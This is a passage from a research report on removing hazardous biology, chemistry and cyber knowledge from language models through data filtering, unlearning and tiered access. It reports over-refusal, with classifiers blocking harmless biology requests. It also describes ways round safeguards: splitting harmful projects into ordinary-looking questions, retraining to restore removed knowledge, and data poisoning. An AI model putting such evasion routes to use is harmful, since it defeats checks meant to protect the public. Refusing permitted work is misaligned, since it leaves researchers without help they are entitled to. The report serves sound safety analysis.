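A capable model might recover missing knowledge without any document, by reasoning from what it still knows. Shumailov and colleagues expect this of models that keep enough knowledge of chemistry, and Barez and colleagues similarly warned about models recombining harmless knowledge. Both groups argue this without measuring it. The measured cases, such as those in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, involve relations between named things, where a few deductions are enough. Laboratory details may require much longer chains of deduction,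 and some will not follow from anything the model knows.

There is some evidence that a model can fail to derive a fact that is derivable in principle. In their arithmetic test, Lee and colleagues aimed to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. Multiplication is repeated addition, yet the model that had never been trained on multiplication was slow to learn it. That network was very small, and a model that can reason at length might do much better.

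If a filtered model produces a fact that the filter was meant to remove, it may have inferred the fact, or it may have learned it from a sentence that the filter missed. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from a collection of English documents because a few of them contained French phrases.

The ability to reason is hard to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering durably removes precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as toxicity. Models also learn planning and troubleshooting, which matter most according to the broad-competence position, from text of every kind.

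The filtered models O'Brien and colleagues released can't establish how much of the filtered knowledge a strong reasoner could rebuild. They are small and were not trained to follow instructions, and even the unfiltered version answers only about half of WMDP's biology questions correctly.

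## What happens as models grow

Most of the models in these experiments are far smaller than the ones people use, so it matters whether hazardous knowledge becomes easier or harder to separate as models grow. In tests so far, larger filtered models have fallen further behind their unfiltered counterparts on the removed subject. But they still have more knowledge of that subject than smaller filtered models, and they may also learn more from the few documents a filter misses.

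### Measuring the gap in training compute

Loss alone is a poor way to compare gaps between models of different sizes, because each further reduction in loss takes more computation than the last. Researchers therefore convert loss into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. They train a series of unfiltered models with increasing compute and plot each one's loss on the removed subject. For any filtered model, they then find the point on this curve with the same loss:

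slowdown = compute for the filtered model / compute for an unfiltered model with the same loss

Suppose unfiltered models have a loss on medical text of 4.00 with 1 unit of compute, 3.60 with 10 units and 3.24 with 100. A filtered model trained with 100 units has a loss of 3.60. An unfiltered model reaches that loss with only 10 units, so the slowdown is a factor of 10. If the filter is narrow, the same calculation for biology text should give a factor close to 1.

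The GRAM scores from Roland and colleagues use a single unfiltered model of the same size, stopped early, and a score of 0.5 corresponds to a twofold slowdown. A large model stopped early usually uses compute less efficiently than a small model trained to the end, so this method tends to give smaller slowdowns.

### Evidence that separation gets easier

Rathi and Radford measured the slowdown on medical text for models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The slowdown grew with model size for both document and token filtering, and was always larger for token filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, it was about 30-fold for document filtering and about 7,000-fold for token removal.

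These slowdowns are easier to picture as model sizes. Training text grew in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. A 30-fold slowdown means the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the series, so the 7,000 figure may depend on extending the curve beyond the measured range.

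The trend was also measured by text prediction, and a model that saw placeholders instead of medical words will predict those words badly, whatever else it understands. The largest models also lost practical ability. Their answers to common health questions scored about ten times lower for correctness after token filtering, while document filtering had a smaller effect. But the smaller unfiltered models did too poorly on medical exams for a useful comparison, so nobody knows whether the trend holds for answering questions.

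Roland and colleagues compared filtering, GRAM and LoRA adapters at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The general training text grew from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens, and specialist text stayed at 1% of that. With all three methods, as models grew, scores on the removed subjects fell further below the unfiltered model's, while scores on general text and the kept subject stayed close to the unfiltered model's. The kept subject was virology, so the trend for removed subjects covers cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code.

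The researchers suggest that small models improve on specialist papers mostly by learning ordinary language, which they can also learn from general text. Larger models have already learned that, so more of their improvement comes from learning the subject itself, which a filtered model can't learn elsewhere. If this is right, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens partly because larger unfiltered models learn more specialist knowledge, not because filters separate that knowledge more cleanly.

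The data has some weaknesses. The researchers trained only one model per method at 2 billion parameters and above. GRAM's virology score was unusually high at 5 billion, which they attribute to a change in the training procedure at that size. Resistance to retraining also seemed to improve with size, but every model was retrained on the same half a million tokens per subject. That is about a fifth of the smallest unfiltered model's original training data on each subject and 0.2% of the largest's, so the retraining attack was relatively weaker against larger models.

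Shilov and colleagues tested Selective Gradient Masking on Spanish and English stories and found that the share of unlabelled Spanish leaking into the general weights fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, the share was between 0.5% and 2%, even when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. But the larger models were also trained on more text, so a smaller share does not necessarily mean that less Spanish leaked in total.

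### Relative and absolute ability

Roland and colleagues note in their blog post on GRAM that filtered models still get better at the removed subjects as they grow. The gap widens because unfiltered models improve faster. The table extends the earlier example, with the unfiltered model's loss falling by 10% for each tenfold increase in compute and the filtered model's by about 5%.

| Compute for each model | Unfiltered loss | Filtered loss | Unfiltered compute that matches the filtered model | Slowdown |
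|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1 | 1 time |
| 100 | 3.24 | 3.60 | 10 | 10 times |
| 10,000 | 2.62 | 3.24 | 100 | 100 times |

As compute rises from 100 units to 10,000, the slowdown grows from 10 times to 100 times. Over the same range, the filtered model's loss falls from 3.60 to 3.24, which the unfiltered model reaches with only 100 units. If a model became dangerous at a loss of 3.24 and compute grew fourfold every year, filtering would only postpone the danger by a little over three years.

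Real models show the same pattern. The filtered protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained still got better at predicting viral mutations as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models helps a developer choose between methods, but the risk of misuse depends on what the filtered model can do.

### Why the trend could reverse

Suppose a filter catches 99% of hazardous documents. If the training data contain 10,000 of them, 100 get through. With 100 times as much text and the same proportion of hazardous documents, 10,000 get through. To keep the number at 100, the developer would need a filter that catches 99.99%.

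This is a problem if a model needs a certain number of documents to learn something, regardless of how much other text it reads. Shilov and colleagues point to research on data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful text in the training data. The number of planted documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. Picking up a planted behaviour is different from learning virology from scattered papers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

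Larger models tend to be more *sample-efficient*, meaning that they learn more from each example, so they might need fewer examples to learn a skill. Rathi and Radford warn of "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering becomes more effective as models grow to a certain size, then less effective as they grow further. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few documents that the filter missed, or from a few examples that a search tool supplies.

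Sample efficiency can also help the developer. Rathi and Radford tested models with up to 521 million parameters and found that, once models were large enough, stricter filters gave a better balance between forgetting the targeted knowledge and keeping the rest. They attribute this to larger models being able to learn benign subjects from the text that remains. The strictest filters still lowered performance on everything.

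Labelling may become harder too. Rathi and Radford labelled their data with language models far more capable than the ones they trained. A developer building the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to do the labelling.

Capable models can also infer things that no single document states. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that language models can piece together general knowledge from hints in their training data. They ask whether unsafe abilities could emerge from text that passed a filter, and say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. A model that reasons at length might reconstruct even more of what the filter removed, but Rathi and Radford note that it would have to write out much of this reasoning, which gives classifiers more text to check.

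The scaling experiments did not test these possibilities directly. The closest evidence from a deployed model is in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was about as good at biology as expected. This was even though OpenAI had filtered the model's data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Halving a dataset is a mild intervention. In the example above, halving the compute would raise the unfiltered model's loss by only about 3%.

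### Unlearning in larger models

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most unlearning experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. *UCD* (2025) attributes this to the computation required. Its method works on a 70-billion-parameter model, but it uses smaller models to adjust the large model's output during generation, so the knowledge stays in the large model's weights.

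*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) fine-tuned models of several sizes on the same material and then made them unlearn part of it. Before unlearning, a tenfold increase in model size multiplied the score for exact reproduction of the material by about 1.9 and the score for paraphrased questions by about 1.3. After unlearning, models of all sizes had forgotten to a similar degree, and the larger ones did better on what they were supposed to keep, perhaps only because they were more capable to begin with. In contrast, RMU removed more neighbouring knowledge from Yi-34B than from the smaller Zephyr-7B, but those two models differ in more than size.

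Unlearning also seems to become less durable with size. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text a model needed to match an unfiltered one, as a share of its original training. This share fell as models grew, and it fell faster for RMU than for filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, and the one trained with token removal needed 13 times as many.

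Models that reason before they answer can also reveal hazardous knowledge in their written reasoning, which a developer who checks only the final answers would miss. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to such a model with 8 billion parameters. Its final answers suggested that it had forgotten the hazardous material in WMDP. But in 19.7% of cases its reasoning still contained relevant knowledge, ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right one, according to another language model acting as judge.

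Unlearning also damaged the ability to reason. In a 14-billion-parameter model, RMU lowered accuracy on three difficult mathematics and science tests, and NPO reduced it to zero on all three. Wang and colleagues did better by also scrambling the model's activations on hazardous reasoning while training it on worked solutions to other problems.

### What would settle the question

The largest model in the GRAM experiments, with 5 billion parameters, is still far from the scale of deployed systems. Developers rarely publish the size of their strongest models, but gpt-oss-120b has more than 20 times as many parameters, and developers now train on trillions of tokens. Training a model that used 120 billion parameters on each of 10 trillion tokens would take about 2,400 times as much compute as training the largest GRAM model. To reach that amount of compute, the trend would have to extend almost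 as far beyond the largest GRAM model, on a logarithmic scale, as it now extends from the smallest to the largest.

The most direct experiment would be to train filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model at several sizes, up to one that can reason at length. Researchers would measure the slowdown and how many questions each model answers correctly. Training a second, unfiltered model at the largest size would be very expensive.

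A cheaper version could use invented facts about a fictional vaccine programme. In a single training run, researchers could include 1,000 documents about some facts, 100 or 10 about others, and none about the rest. The omitted facts would include some that can be derived from the remaining text and some that cannot, such as arbitrary strain codes. If larger models learned strain codes from fewer documents, filters would have to become more accurate as models grow. If larger models worked out the derivable facts without any documents about them, a more accurate filter would not help.

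## Costs to researchers and access by level of trust

Removing hazardous knowledge from a model also takes it away from people who use it to prevent harm. Virologists and vaccine developers lose help with the viruses they study, and toxicologists with the poisons they try to keep out of medicines. Public-health staff may need the same virology in the first days of an outbreak, and security teams must understand how an attacker could exploit a flaw before they can fix it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of useful work that involves dangerous material. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

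Most evidence about the burden on researchers comes from blocked requests because, as Anthropic notes, companies currently limit access through classifiers and refusals. To a virologist, a blocked answer looks much the same as one the model lacks the knowledge to give, but lifting a block is easier than restoring missing knowledge.

### What the restrictions have cost

The clearest figures are for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked. When a classifier flags a request, the system sends it to a less capable model, which by August was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic expected the classifier to flag many harmless requests, but the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, and in its tests the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about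 85%.

After the update, about 85% fewer test requests went to the weaker model. Anthropic had evidently decided that the rest did not need blocking. Because the figure is relative, it doesn't show what share of all biology requests the system still diverts. The change mainly helped clinicians and people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

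How much a blocked researcher loses depends on the model they get instead. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said in August that biologists and chemists would be limited to Opus-class models for the time being. Benchmark results in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* give a rough idea of the difference. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%. The public Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos with different safeguards, scored 74.6%, so its safeguards lowered the score by 0.7 points. Like an overall MMLU score, this average could hide a large loss in one field. In protein design, the difference between Mythos and Opus was smaller, at 85.1% for Mythos and 82.6% for Opus with its safeguards off.

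These figures measure models, and the evidence about effects on researchers is mostly anecdotal. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would reroute questions about biology and chemistry. At launch, Anthropic called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal". OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers". None of these statements quantifies lost time or abandoned projects. Marshall and colleagues tested refusals more systematically, but they used prompts written for a benchmark, not requests from working scientists.

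### Four ways to give trusted users more

Developers can reduce these costs by giving the public a restricted system and vetted users a fuller one. There are four main designs, which differ in where the hazardous knowledge is kept:

| Design | What the public system lacks | Who holds the full version | What a leak would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Knowledge filtered out or unlearned | The developer, for vetted users | Everything, if the fuller model leaks |
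| Removable modules | Knowledge in the deleted modules | The developer, for vetted users | Everything, if the modules leak with the core |
| Filtered model with a trusted database | Knowledge filtered out | Whoever runs the database | A sorted collection of hazardous documents, if the database leaks |
| One full model behind access checks | Nothing, because the checks only withhold answers | The developer | Everything, with no checks attached |

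With the first three designs, a stolen copy of the public model would still lack the removed knowledge, although further training could restore some of it. With the fourth, the public and vetted users share one set of weights, so anyone who stole the weights would also get the hazardous knowledge. The fourth design also depends on the checks working every time.

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) considers separate models robust but impractical, because a developer might have to train and maintain dozens of variants. Modules avoid this because one training run yields many configurations. Anthropic suggests deleting the virology module for most users and keeping it for trusted deployments.

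Wybitul proposes another use for modules, in which they stay in the model that everyone uses. When a question activates the virology module, an outside program checks whether the user has clearance and blocks the answer if they don't. Someone who kept the module inactive to avoid the check would also lose access to the knowledge in it. To build such a model, a developer would make a model unlearn the restricted subjects and then distil the result into a new network with a module for each subject. The proposal is entirely theoretical, and it gives up the main protection against theft because the public model contains every module.

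The database design comes from *Deep Ignorance* and relies on filtered models being able to use documents they are given. A developer could keep the hazardous papers in a database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. This makes access easy to change, since an administrator could open a set of papers to health agencies during an outbreak and close it again afterwards. But the database mainly protects information that members of the public could not find and paste into the prompt themselves, and collecting that information in one place makes it more attractive to steal.

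### How access checks would work

Wybitul's main proposal is the fourth design. It has four parts:

1. Experts divide sensitive knowledge into categories by field and level of risk.
2. They decide what proof a user needs for each category. In Wybitul's example, basic biology is open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and knowledge of viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate.
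3. While the model writes an answer, a classifier checks which category it belongs to.
4. If the user lacks clearance, the system refuses and explains which proof would help. In uncertain cases it can write the answer but log it and review it before the user sees it.

The paper opens with the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, which could be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it. The influenza vaccine team needs to ask this routinely. But a team that works only with seasonal strains may have no reason to hold a certificate for dangerous pathogens, so requiring one for access could exclude people the requirement was meant to admit.

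Access checks cannot leave researchers worse off if they apply only to requests that the model would otherwise refuse, because a researcher can either prove who they are or accept the refusal they would have got anyway. The checks burden researchers when developers extend them to questions that models now answer freely. Wybitul sees a reason to extend them, since someone can split a harmful project into questions that each look ordinary.

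To estimate the burden on users, Wybitul considers a deliberately crude system that requires verification for every question about pathogens. It would affect about 0.85% of all queries. He notes that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen prompts and answers, wrongly refuse around 0.5%. Each user would need only one identity check, costing less than $2. The 0.85% average is somewhat misleading, however, because the affected queries could include nearly all of a virologist's questions.

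### Greenblatt and O'Brien on narrow filtering

The designs with a filtered public model are worthwhile only if filtering makes that model less dangerous without ruining it for ordinary science. In a 2026 discussion with Kyle O'Brien, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt passed on Jerry Wei's explanation of why Anthropic, where Wei works on safeguards, had not chosen filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons. Wei said removing only text directly about weapons had a relatively small effect on what models could do. He thought a larger effect would probably require removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, and he expected filtering to become less useful as models do more of their own research with tools.

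O'Brien said his team had seen more encouraging results with small models, where replacing the removed documents with extra general biology had prevented most of the damage to benign knowledge. He asked whether Anthropic had tried this, how sophisticated its filter was, and whether it had tested models with exam questions or with realistic tasks.

The two results are compatible. O'Brien's team showed that a small model can lack particular facts, while Anthropic wanted assurance that a much more capable model with tools could not help someone build a weapon. Neither result shows how narrowly filtering can target hazardous knowledge, because Wei gave no figures and O'Brien's team did not measure the loss of harmless virology.

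O'Brien also argued that a filter may not need to be so precise, because relatively few people need the removed knowledge. A general model covering biology up to about the first year of a PhD could serve more than 99% of users. The developer would then take a copy from partway through training, train it further on the removed text, and offer it to registered biologists. Because filtered models can learn the removed material later, this second model would cost much less than the separate training run that Anthropic assumed.

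The 99% figure is O'Brien's illustration, not a measurement. It is roughly consistent with Wybitul's estimate that 0.85% of queries concern pathogens, although that estimate refers to queries and the 99% refers to people. The proposal also does not address Wei's point about tools, because a filtered public model could still search for some of the knowledge it lacks.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI offer

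Both companies now run programmes close to the fourth design. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life-science professionals access to Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work. In August the company was still working with the US government to set up access to Mythos-class models for this field. Mythos 5.2, the newest of these models, is available only to vetted organisations. By default, Anthropic keeps these organisations' data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

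Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its generally available models block most cybersecurity work. Since October, qualifying security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks. Applicants describe their work and confirm that they have the security controls their level requires.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its ordinary models, while GPT-Rosalind, its most capable life-science model, has a separate arrangement. To get access to the ordinary models, organisations must prove their identity and have a research purpose that fits their mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public-health work, biosecurity and supervised teaching. In its terms, OpenAI asks customers to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse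 by their staff and a named person who oversees access. Customers must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April for selected enterprise customers (Axios, *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, 2026). It offered US federal agencies early access in May (Buntz, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, 2026), and by June the model was open to eligible organisations worldwide (Tarre, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). OpenAI's *Request access* form requires a project with clear public benefit and limits use to people with an approved need. Applicants must also pass a government ID check.

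### Who gets left out

These conditions are easier for large institutions to meet. A drug company already has compliance staff and a security department, while a laboratory of five people may have neither. OpenAI also requires most customers to cover its costs if someone breaches the terms using their access and a third party makes a claim. A small laboratory may be unable to take that risk. Independent security researchers can apply to Anthropic, but only for the Defense level, according to its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*.

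Researchers in poorer countries face further obstacles because the certificates a developer accepts may not exist where they work. Wybitul suggests that developers work with regional authorities and approve people individually in the meantime. That would help, but a company has less information about an unfamiliar institution and may find it easier to refuse its researchers.

Governments can also restrict access by nationality. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Anthropic cut off all users because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. After the government lifted the controls, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. A foreign vaccine team that relied on the model could have suddenly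 lost access despite doing nothing wrong.

Better identity checks would make such cut-offs more precise but would reduce users' privacy. According to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, Anthropic may store a scan of a user's ID, a photo or video, and measurements of their face. An access system also links a person's name to their questions, so a leak could expose a scientist's unpublished work.

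Even a perfect identity check would not reveal what someone intends to do. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support developing biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Such people may have genuine qualifications and jobs. Anthropic also cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes, whose staff could also hold real credentials. Vetting therefore works better against amateurs than against professionals, and developers still have to monitor the people they approve. OpenAI's rules on staff misuse and Anthropic's data retention both serve this purpose.

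Access by level of trust doesn't work for models that people can download. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't check who runs them or withdraw access from someone who misuses them. It can filter the training data or delete modules before release and keep a fuller version on its own servers, but it has to decide what to leave out before it knows who the users will be. O'Brien considers filtering more important for these models because users can easily remove their other safeguards. The missing knowledge would most affect scientists who cannot pass vetting, since a downloaded model may be the only one they can use for this work.
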